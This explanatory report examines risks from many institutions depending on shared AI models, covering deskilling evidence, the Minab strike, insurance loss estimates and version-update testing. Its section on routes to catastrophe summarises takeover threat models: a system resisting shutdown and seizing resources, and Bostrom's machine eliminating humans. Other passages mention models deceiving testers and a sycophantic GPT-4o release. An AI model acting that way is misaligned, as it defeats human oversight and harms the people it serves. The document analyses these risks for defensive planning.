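Each of these steps can be reasonable. Suppose the nurses misjudged 20% of patients before the tool arrived and misjudge 10% with it. After years of reliance, they misjudge 30% when the tool is down, which is 1% of the time. The overall error rate is then 10.2%, about half what it was before the tool arrived. But during an outage, patients get worse care than they did before the hospital bought the tool. If a common shock causes the outage, care worsens on the same day at every hospital that shares the model.

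### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen. Its use depended on the date of the examination, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they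 did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They did not measure motivation or focus, and they compared two periods instead of assigning some doctors to use AI and others to work without it. Other things also changed that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

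Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had it. Randomised trials suggest that such software adds about eight percentage points. Either relying on the AI had lowered the doctors' own detection rate by as much as the AI added, or something unrelated had lowered detection in all the examinations. Detection rates also fell the most at the centres where they had been highest, which could simply mean that an unusually good period had ended.

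A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the starting rate. The trial can't exclude a modest loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

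Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would reassure a hospital that permanently gives up its tool, but an outage is more like the Polish situation because staff suddenly lose a tool they were still using.

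There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, says there is no established remedy, according to Scientific American.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Reliance can also weaken people's checks on a machine's output. Press reports allege that this contributed to a strike on a school in Iran, though other accounts dispute it.

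The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while other reports give 123 children. The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which were a lawful target, as the legal journal Just Security explains.

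American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes how to strike it.

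Most accounts of the cause rely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In March, a preliminary inquiry pointed to an American strike and a probable error in the target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite the headline, the review listed reliance on Palantir's system as only one factor, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) adds old satellite images to the list. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

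Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives the opposing account, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets analysts had compiled over decades. Analysts either missed the school or failed to record it, although business listings included it and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. People would have reviewed the target again a day or two before the strike. They could have asked for a software comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. If this account is correct, more use of AI might have prevented the strike.

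The accounts are partly compatible. Analysts may have made the original error, and a fast system with fewer people checking it may have made the error harder to catch. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell whether reliance on AI had that effect in Minab.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran within Maven at the time, and Albergotti says its job was to scan and summarise documents. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Even the military may have difficulty finding out. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson saying there was "no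 way of knowing" whether other strikes had involved AI.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it just copies existing procedures. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. At that pace, if one in 1,000 entries on a target list is out of date and nobody catches it, there would be 13 mistaken strikes a month, whoever compiled the list.

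### Sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe

Some researchers think dependence on AI could eventually threaten civilisation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writing on existential risk from AI is about a sudden event caused by one extremely capable system. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event makes it collapse.

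The decisive hypothesis usually combines these premises:

- A system can be extremely intelligent and have any goal, including a harmful one.
- Almost any goal gives the system reasons to avoid being shut down and to gather resources.
- The world's infrastructure is so closely connected to the system that its actions quickly affect everything.
- Nothing pushes back. More computing power makes the system more capable, which helps it to obtain still more.

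The standard illustration of the risk from one highly capable system is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

The accumulative hypothesis replaces each part of this story:

- Many AI systems cause limited disruptions, each in its own area.
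- A disruption spreads along particular connections and does not reach everything at once.
- Disruptions that meet make one another worse.
- As damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct it, until a trigger causes a collapse with no recovery.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices have become entry points for attackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

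The scenario shows how separate harms could combine, but it is a poor example of a small final shock, because a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

This argument depends heavily on the premise that society becomes less able to correct itself. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to institutions each year, and each year society repairs half of the damage already there. The damage levels off at 20 units, where repairs match new damage. If society then becomes able to repair only a tenth of the existing damage each year, the total climbs towards 100 units, even though AI still adds only 10 units a year. If collapse becomes possible at 60 units, society reaches that point in the seventh year after the drop in repairs.

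Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but because societies recovered, it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Critics might also say that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should build monitoring systems and simulations to deal with it. This answer gives a reason to study the hypothesis, but it does not establish where the thresholds lie or how close society is to them.

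### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions depend on people's work and thinking, so they can't neglect people's needs for long without failing themselves. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

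If AI replaces human work, people have less influence over companies and governments. A strike has little force against a company that can use AI instead, and people who lose their wages have less to spend. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Where the economy already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

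Trouble in one area then makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Eventually people can no longer control resources or affect outcomes. In the milder version, they may still be comfortable, living on investments or payments from the state, but most of the economy no longer serves their purposes. In the worse version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

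No company needs to intend this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that insist on close human oversight would be at a competitive disadvantage. They also expect the process to begin before AI can do all the work, because firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. The hospital that no longer teaches nurses to sort patients by hand is a small-scale example.

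### Would people notice and correct the harm?

Societies often correct harms they can see. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after the problem became obvious. If AI began to impoverish people or take away their influence, voters could demand higher taxes on profits from AI or limits on its use.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions people would use to resist are also under pressure. A government might try to protect jobs, but companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to change its policy. Rising output could also hide people's loss of influence, since they may feel better off while it happens. These are reasons correction might fail, but they don't show that it would. OpenAI's case was easier in one respect, because a single company could see the complaints and reverse the change. Nobody has that power over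 millions of separate decisions to replace people.

Another reason for doubt is that past technology has generally made people better off and created new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex ones, whereas AI may come to do almost every kind of mental work better than people.

That answer makes the argument depend on AI capable enough to replace people nearly everywhere, though not on a sudden jump in ability or a machine that seeks power. The colonoscopy results are therefore weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. Doctors who find fewer adenomas without AI still have jobs, wages and votes. A long decline in labour's 60% share of the American economy would be much better evidence, particularly if governments also became less responsive to voters.

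### Comparing the two kinds of risk

The harm from slow dependence is usually far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the table uses more ordinary terms to compare it with the danger from a single capable system.

| | Slow dependence on many models | One highly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outage, withdrawal or attack after people have lost the means to cope | Misuse, or a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend |
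| Speed | Years to build up, perhaps minutes to fail | Possibly too fast for people to respond |
| Warning signs | Staff who can't work without the model, fallbacks that nobody has tried, rising costs of leaving | Dangerous abilities or deception during tests |
| Reversibility | Easy at first, then harder as skills and staff disappear | Possibly none once people lose control of the system |
| Who can act | Thousands of deployers and the regulators of each sector | A few providers and their governments |
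| What testing one model reveals | Its error rate, but not how well people would manage without it | Much about its abilities, less about how it will behave when nobody is testing it |

The speeds in the table make the warning signs easy to misuse. A hospital has years to notice that its nurses are losing practice, but the problem does not become urgent in any particular month. A provider that finds a dangerous ability in a new model has an obvious time to act, before release, but may have little time afterwards.

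Both risks can come from the same model. Deployers have good reason to choose the most capable model they can afford, so the model with the most dangerous abilities may also be the one that most hospitals, banks and power companies use. In that case, slow dependence would create a world closely connected to a single system, which is one premise of the decisive hypothesis.

Dependence also weakens the simplest defence, which is to switch the model off. If 200 hospitals use a model for triage and have no working fallback, shutting it down when it misbehaves would stop triage in all of them. Officials would have to weigh that certain harm against an uncertain danger from the model, and they might hesitate when delay would do the most harm.

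### Pacing frontier models or strengthening society

Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks need central control of advanced AI, similar to the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks need many oversight bodies, each watching its own sector and sharing what it learns with the others. Two proposals from November 2026 differ in emphasis in a similar way.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies that build the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory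 capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), also expect AI to keep improving quickly and transform society. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology does. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They urge governments to reform institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

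If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, institutions have more time to prepare but also more time to become dependent on AI. Staff at a hospital that adopts AI over ten years could gradually lose their old skills during that time. Resilience therefore requires keeping those skills in use.

Each proposal would partly fill a gap left by the other. An evaluator inside a company might discover that a model deceives its testers, but testing the model would not reveal that 200 hospitals had stopped training nurses to work without it. A wait of 60 to 90 days may be long enough to test a model but far too short for a hospital to rebuild its triage staff. A hospital that rehearses outages could keep treating patients after a provider withdrew a dangerous model, but this would not stop anyone from building one.

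The case for delaying AI's use in building its successors is strongest if AI will soon do most AI research itself, because each dangerous model could then quickly help produce a stronger one. The case for resilience does not depend on that forecast, because services will sometimes lose access to a model even if no model ever becomes dangerous, as the suspension of two models in Europe in June 2026 showed.

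## How exposure to shared models is measured

To prepare for the loss of a model, a hospital or regulator needs to know which services would fail without it. There are few past failures to learn from, so analysts have to identify which services depend on which models, then estimate what it would cost if those services failed together.

### Mapping what each service depends on

An inventory lists the AI tools that an organisation uses. A dependency map traces each critical service through its tool to the model, version, cloud and data source underneath. The analyst builds the map from contracts, invoices, records of calls to providers' APIs, and suppliers' answers to questions. Part of a map for one region's emergency care might look like this:

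| Service | Supplier | Model and version | Cloud | Main data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Supplier 1 | Model A, fixed version | Cloud X | Hospital records |
| Drug checks | Supplier 2 | Model A, alias | Cloud Y | Drug database |
| Ambulance dispatch | Supplier 3 | Model B, fixed version | Cloud X | Road maps |

The analyst then counts the critical services that depend on each component. A flaw in every version of Model A would affect both triage and drug checks, and an outage at Cloud X would stop both triage and dispatch. A list of suppliers would not show this overlap, because no supplier appears twice, and the services would look like three separate risks. If the provider pointed the alias at a faulty new version, only the drug checks would be affected at first.

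A map of the AI supply chain could in principle go back as far as the machines that make computer chips. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, a company that models risks for insurers, divide the chain into eight layers. They expect joint losses to come mostly from the layers nearest the customer, which is a reason to map those first. They explain that a scan from outside can establish that a company uses Claude, but not easily what for. Questionnaires fill some of the gap, but the answers soon go out of date, and even honest ones are likely to be incomplete.

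Maps also miss chatbots that staff use without permission, and an unannounced model update can make an entry wrong. Even a complete map shows only which services are connected, not how badly each would fail.

### The concentration index

The Herfindahl index reduces a map to a single number. Economists use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. For AI models, the analyst squares each model's share of the services and adds up the squares:

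concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Concentration can be measured with an index that adds up the squares of market shares. For ten products with equal shares, the index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If seven of them run on one foundation model and three on another, the index by model is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. This is also the probability that two products picked at random, with repeats allowed, run on the same model. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of models, which here is about 1.7, even though buyers see ten products.

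The index depends on what counts as the same model. Suppose the seven products use three versions of their model, split four, two and one. Counting the versions separately lowers the index to 0.30, which is the right figure for a fault in a single version. For a flaw common to all the versions, the right figure is 0.58. If both models run on one cloud, the index for an outage of that cloud is 1. An analyst therefore needs a separate index for each kind of fault.

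Equal weighting also counts a tool that drafts letters the same as one that sorts emergency patients. Suppose the three products on Model B triage emergency patients, and losing one of them for a day would do six times as much harm as losing one of the seven on Model A. Suppose also that two of the triage products have fallbacks that preserve 80% of the service, while the other eight products have none.

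| Weighting | Model A's share | Model B's share | Index | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products equal | 70% | 30% | 0.58 | 10 |
| By criticality | 28% | 72% | 0.60 | 25 |
| By criticality, less what fallbacks preserve | 45% | 55% | 0.50 | 15.4 |

Weighting by criticality barely changes the index, even though it makes losing Model B worse than losing Model A. The index also doesn't measure the size of the loss. If every product gained a fallback that preserved 90% of its service, the potential loss would fall by 90%, but the shares and the index would stay the same as in the second row. The weighted loss for each model is more informative. With the existing fallbacks, it is 7 for Model A and 8.4 for Model B.

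Real figures of this kind are scarce. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which brings financial firms, technology companies and researchers together with British regulators, discussed concentration in June 2026, after members had surveyed their professional network. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the replies suggested that concentration arises particularly in models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. They also pointed to greater reliance on online software run by suppliers, which may be harder to replace than a model a firm hosts itself. The minutes give no sample size or market shares, so nobody can calculate an index from them, and the network may not represent the whole sector.

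Another weakness of the index is that it treats different models as unrelated. If the two models' failures have a correlation of r, the analyst can add 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × r to the 0.58, which gives 0.79 when r is 0.5. But r has to come from testing the products.

### Testing whether products fail on the same cases

A joint-failure test runs one set of cases with known correct answers through several deployers' complete products, including each product's instructions, filters and fine-tuning, and counts the cases that all of them get wrong. Suppose two triage tools each fail on 100 of 2,000 past patients, and 40 of those patients are the same. If the errors were independent, there would be about five shared failures. When one tool misjudges a patient, there is a 40% chance that the other does too. The count of 40 is the same whatever baseline the analyst chooses, but the baseline affects how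 much of the excess is attributed to similar models and how much to difficult patients.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing models on deployers' own cases. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that models can become more alike when developers tune them to a narrow set of tests (*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Insurance Business).

Failures shared by several products may be too rare for an ordinary test to find. Three independent tools that each fail 5% of the time would all fail on one case in 8,000. A test on 2,000 cases would probably find no such failure, but even then, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be 12 times as high as independence implies.

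No deployer can run the test alone, since it would need its competitors' products and cases they could all legally use. Members of the consortium raised the same difficulty at its workshop on contagion. They noted that correlated errors might spread gradually and become apparent only when someone compares firms, and they thought effective tests might have to cover several firms at once. Even then, the result applies only to the versions tested, and past cases can't include a situation that is new to all the products.

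### Withdrawing the model, or making it wrong

In a withdrawal test, a deployer switches the model off and records how much of its normal work it still completes each hour. The main result is how long the service stays above an acceptable minimum.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 suggests how severe the test should be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that new US export controls took effect at once and covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later. If a clinic processes 200 referrals a day with a model and 160 without it, an afternoon's test leaves about 20 referrals waiting, which staff can clear by working late, while a 19-day outage would leave 760.

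Testing deployers one at a time can also miss a shortage of backup capacity. Suppose ten hospitals each switch successfully from Model A to Model B in separate tests, but Model B's provider has spare capacity for only four of them. If Model A then failed, six hospitals would have no model. The analyst has to test the hospitals together, or at least ask each one which model it would switch to.

A model that gives wrong answers can do more damage than one that gives none, because people go on using it. To measure this, a tester replays stored cases with errors planted in the model's output and records how many get past staff and software, and how long it takes before someone raises the alarm. The estimate is then

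harmful decisions = decisions per day × share wrong × share missed × days until detection

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 10% of them are wrong, staff miss half of the errors, and the problem takes three days to detect, then 150 harmful decisions get through. The true number could well be higher, because staff look harder for mistakes when they know a test is under way.

### Wargames and system-wide exercises

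Consortium members cautioned against trying to forecast particular outcomes of AI-driven contagion and preferred wargaming. In a wargame, people from providers, deployers and regulators play their own roles while the organisers reveal a crisis step by step. Participants might discover that eight hospitals would all send their ambulances to the same neighbour, or that nobody has the authority to switch off a shared tool. The exercise produces a list of possible failures without probabilities, and it covers only crises that the organisers thought of.

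The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario has a similar purpose, but it tests the resilience of the whole financial sector to a hypothetical shock, whereas ordinary stress tests examine banks and insurers individually. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Rees, 2026) reports that AI was among the options for the next exercise, though as of October the Bank had made no decision. The current exercise, on private markets, includes some AI disruption, but only as a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development, not as the failure of a model that many banks use.

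### How insurers estimate the largest joint loss

Insurers must price these scenarios because one fault could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. They start from a single point of failure, such as one foundation model, and list the policyholders who depend on it. They then assume how long the failure lasts, estimate each policyholder's loss, apply the policy terms and add up the payments.

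Suppose 1,400 of an insurer's customers use Model A, which fails for three days. Each customer whose work stops loses $200,000 a day, and the policies pay from the second day, so the insurer owes each of them $400,000. If work stops at all 1,400, the insurer owes $560 million. If most of them use the model only for drafting and work stops at 400, it owes $160 million. The insurer can't tell these cases apart using a scan that shows which customers use the model but not what they use it for.

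The same fault may also lead to claims under several kinds of insurance policy. CyberCube gives insurers a grid of six families of AI event and their lines of business, in which they can mark each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed map, comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people coded each combination, mostly from what insurers publish, so the map shows what insurers say they cover, not what they would pay. The researchers consider dependence on a few foundation models the only new problem for insurability, because an upstream failure could affect the customers of many insurers at once.

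There is some disagreement about how large the worst loss could be. The actuaries' magazine Actuarial Review cites an argument by the academic Tom Johansmeyer that cyber events have a lower ceiling than other systemic risks because people can reverse them. In the same article, Jess Fung of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter points out that some AI mishaps do irreparable damage. A ceiling based on outages, where the systems eventually come back, may therefore be much too low for a model that gives wrong medical advice. Loss estimates are imprecise even for outages that have already happened. Insurance Business cites industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025.

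When insurers have no past losses to study, they ask experts. In a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, respondents rated four AI loss scenarios for plausibility and size of loss. The overall score is the product of the two ratings. Respondents found the cyber scenario more plausible than the one involving professional indemnity, which covers bad advice and similar errors (3.42 against 2.82). But professional indemnity had the higher overall score, 10.72 against 9.82, because they expected its losses to be larger. Insurers can use such scores to rank scenarios, but not to estimate losses in money. Respondents also rated each scenario separately, although a single faulty model could trigger several of them.

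### Why there are so few claims to learn from

To calculate an expected shortfall, an insurer needs probabilities as well as sizes. Normally it would take them from past claims.

Records of AI losses are sparse, partly because the technology is new and partly because of how insurers record losses. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that confirmed AI claims understate the real exposure, since many losses fall under policies for cyber incidents, directors' liability and other general risks. If a chatbot invents a legal citation and a law firm pays compensation, the insurer may record only professional negligence. If a company's AI harms only the company, the loss may not be insured, in which case there is no claim to record.

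*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the insurers' group the Geneva Association, reports a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The study calls this willingness surprisingly high and advises caution. The responses are evidence of what buyers worry about, but they don't measure how often AI fails.

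The study also compared generative AI with the standard criteria for an insurable risk. In its summary, the Geneva Association lists the largest possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information as the main problems. Jia and colleagues suggest using simulation to make up for the shortage of data on past losses, though someone must still supply the failure rates. They also found that firms that had experienced severe AI failures were more eager to buy insurance. If those firms buy most of the policies, future claims will overstate the risk to other firms.

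Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen based a more recent study, *The AI Resilience Challenge* (23 November 2026), on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Its main distinction is between concentration and correlation, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Concentration means that organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision logic, without a common outage that anyone would notice. The study recommends mapping dependencies beyond direct suppliers and testing whether critical work can continue without the AI.

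It did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. So it supports the claim that insurance professionals consider joint failure plausible, though most of the evidence comes from one insurer.

The study proposes measuring exposure indirectly, by watching the insurance market for rising premiums, lower coverage limits, new exclusions and heavier demands for documentation. These signs are mixed so far. Leung and colleagues found insurers adding AI exclusions to some liability policies, but Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI. Premiums also move with competition and interest rates, so I expect them to be a slow and noisy signal of shared exposure.

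### What incident databases can and can't show

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely mainly on news reports, so they count events that someone noticed, connected with AI and thought worth publishing. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from their totals because they don't record how often AI systems are used, and a rise may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

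A shared cause is particularly easy to miss. If one update to a shared model makes triage tools underrate strokes in 200 hospitals, three local newspapers might each report a death and name a different product. An incident database would then list three unconnected incidents. To connect them, the reports would need to include the model's version and the time of the error, which reporters seldom know and hospitals may not know either.

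Even the 17 incidents in CyberCube's report, chosen to illustrate risks to insurers, are mostly separate cases. Many are lawsuits over a single product or accident. Only one, the withdrawal of Fable 5, cut off all of a model's users at once.

Pooling the hospitals' records could make a faulty update much easier to detect. If each of the 200 hospitals normally has one serious triage error a week and an update raises the rate by 30%, no single hospital would notice the change from 1 to 1.3. But the combined total would rise from 200 to about 260. Chance alone rarely moves that total by more than about 30, so the increase would be detectable within a week. If the press reported one error in 100, the public database would go only from two incidents a week to between two and three.

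Some consortium members wanted more standardised reporting of AI incidents so that firms could learn from one another's failures. Another workshop proposed that firms work out the minimum evidence they need to diagnose a failure. For a shared failure, that evidence would have to include the exact model version.

### The missing data and who holds them

A credible estimate of joint losses would combine several kinds of record that different organisations now keep separately, if anyone keeps them at all.

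| Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|
| Which critical services use which model version | Deployers and their suppliers; providers see accounts and volumes, but often not the purpose |
| When each fault began and ended, and the share of requests it affected | Providers and cloud companies |
| Wrong decisions and the harm they did | Deployers, if they check |
| Different products' results on the same cases | Hardly anyone; a regulator or a joint testing body could collect them |
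| How much work continues without the model | Deployers that have run withdrawal tests |
| Financial losses | Insurers for claims, deployers for everything else |

With these records, an analyst could estimate the size of a joint loss fairly soon, because people can already test dependencies and fallbacks. Estimating its probability would take much longer. Suppose five providers opened complete records for the past three years and none contained a fault that had hit all of a model's users. By the rule of three, those 15 provider-years without an event would still be compatible with a rate as high as one such fault every five years at each provider, or one a year among the five.

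Small faults are more common than large ones, so analysts could estimate the reach of large faults from records of how far small ones reached, such as Anthropic's account of its 2025 routing fault. This method assumes that large faults differ from small ones only in size, but the suspension of Fable 5 came from a government order, which analysts could not have predicted from any record of software faults.

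## How organisations and regulators control model updates

Suppose the provider of the triage tool's model releases version 5 and plans to retire version 4 in three months. A careful hospital has pinned version 4, so the tool keeps using it for patients while staff examine the new version. Pinning protects the hospital if the provider redirects an alias to version 5, but not if the provider changes the serving software or filters without changing the version name.

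Staff then run both versions on a fixed test set of past cases for which clinicians have agreed the correct triage levels. They run each case several times because the same version can give different answers to the same question. The test set can't include kinds of patient the hospital has never seen. It also becomes less useful if staff keep adjusting the tool's instructions until the tool passes, so they should hold some cases back for a final test.

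A better average can hide negative flips, so the hospital compares the versions separately for each type of risk, such as missed emergencies, needless escalations and output that other software can't read. Suppose version 5 raises accuracy on 2,000 patients from 90% to 93% but misses 12 of the 100 life-threatening cases, up from six with version 4. With only 100 such cases, the difference could be chance, and comparisons are less reliable for rarer dangers.

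### Setting the pass mark

The hospital should set its pass mark before it sees any results. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 cases without a dangerous error to support a claim that the rate of such errors is below 1%. Testing for five risks that arise in different kinds of patient would take about 1,500 cases.

A pass mark of zero failures also rejects some good versions. A version with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail a 300-case test about 26% of the time. A 473-case test that allows one failure gives the same assurance that the error rate is below 1%, but would reject the good version only 8% of the time.

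Retesting a version until it passes weakens the test. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test in one attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh cases.

### Trial, monitoring and rollback

If version 5 passes, the hospital tries it on 5% of its 200 daily patients, which covers 140 patients in two weeks. A fault that affects one patient in 50 has a 94% chance of appearing in that time, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 13% chance. If the tool's supplier ran the same trial across 200 hospitals of this size, it would cover 28,000 patients, and the rarer fault would appear about 28 times. Neither trial would reveal a fault that arises only under full load.

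During the trial, staff monitor signs that appear quickly, such as the share of patients at each level and how often nurses override the tool. If version 5 gave everyone the middle level, staff could notice after about ten patients, or one day of the trial. A missed stroke may take much longer to discover. A fall in overrides is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the tool has improved or that nurses have stopped checking.

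If version 5 causes problems, the hospital rolls back to version 4. Suppose version 5 harms 1% of patients and staff take three days to notice. Across the 200 hospitals, the trial would harm 60 patients, while a full release would harm 1,200. Rollback can't help those 60, and it works only while the provider still offers version 4 and the hospital's other software still accepts its output.

After a successful trial, a named clinician approves version 5 for general use and records the exact version and the test results. This last check can catch problems other than model errors, such as a rise in escalations that the hospital has no beds for. It can't catch a fault that the earlier steps missed, and it can become a formality if updates arrive every month.

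### Compatibility gates

*Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti and colleagues, combines several of these steps into a routine. The deployer first writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements for the model's behaviour, and then groups its tests by risk. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and stops the update for review if any group falls short. For a programming assistant, the contract might require more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to have the right format, and no security violations. After a failure, staff can rewrite prompts, change the workflow or use the fallback, and then test again.

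The researchers tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They entered each prompt by hand three to five times in Claude's web interface. Code for logging users in and querying databases stayed fairly stable, while structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 once wrapped its results in metadata. Either change could break a program that reads the output, yet might not show up in an average score.

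The trial is too small to show how well a gate would work. Even if all 25 prompts had passed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 11%, or about 31% within each group of about eight prompts. Repeating a prompt measures how much its answers vary, but adds little evidence about other prompts. The researchers also chose their thresholds by intuition, and sometimes compared small models with large ones instead of comparing successive versions.

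One database function passed every test on Sonnet 4 and failed a security test the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced update, but chance explains the result equally well, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

### Suspending agents when their model changes

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents at financial institutions. Whenever the underlying model changes, the institution immediately suspends the agent and discards its baseline, a statistical summary of the agent's normal reasoning. The agent returns to use only after it passes a new set of tests and has a new baseline. The rule allows no exceptions for agents in the top two of three risk tiers. The rationale is that the old baseline no longer describes the agent, so monitoring against it could produce false alarms or false reassurance.

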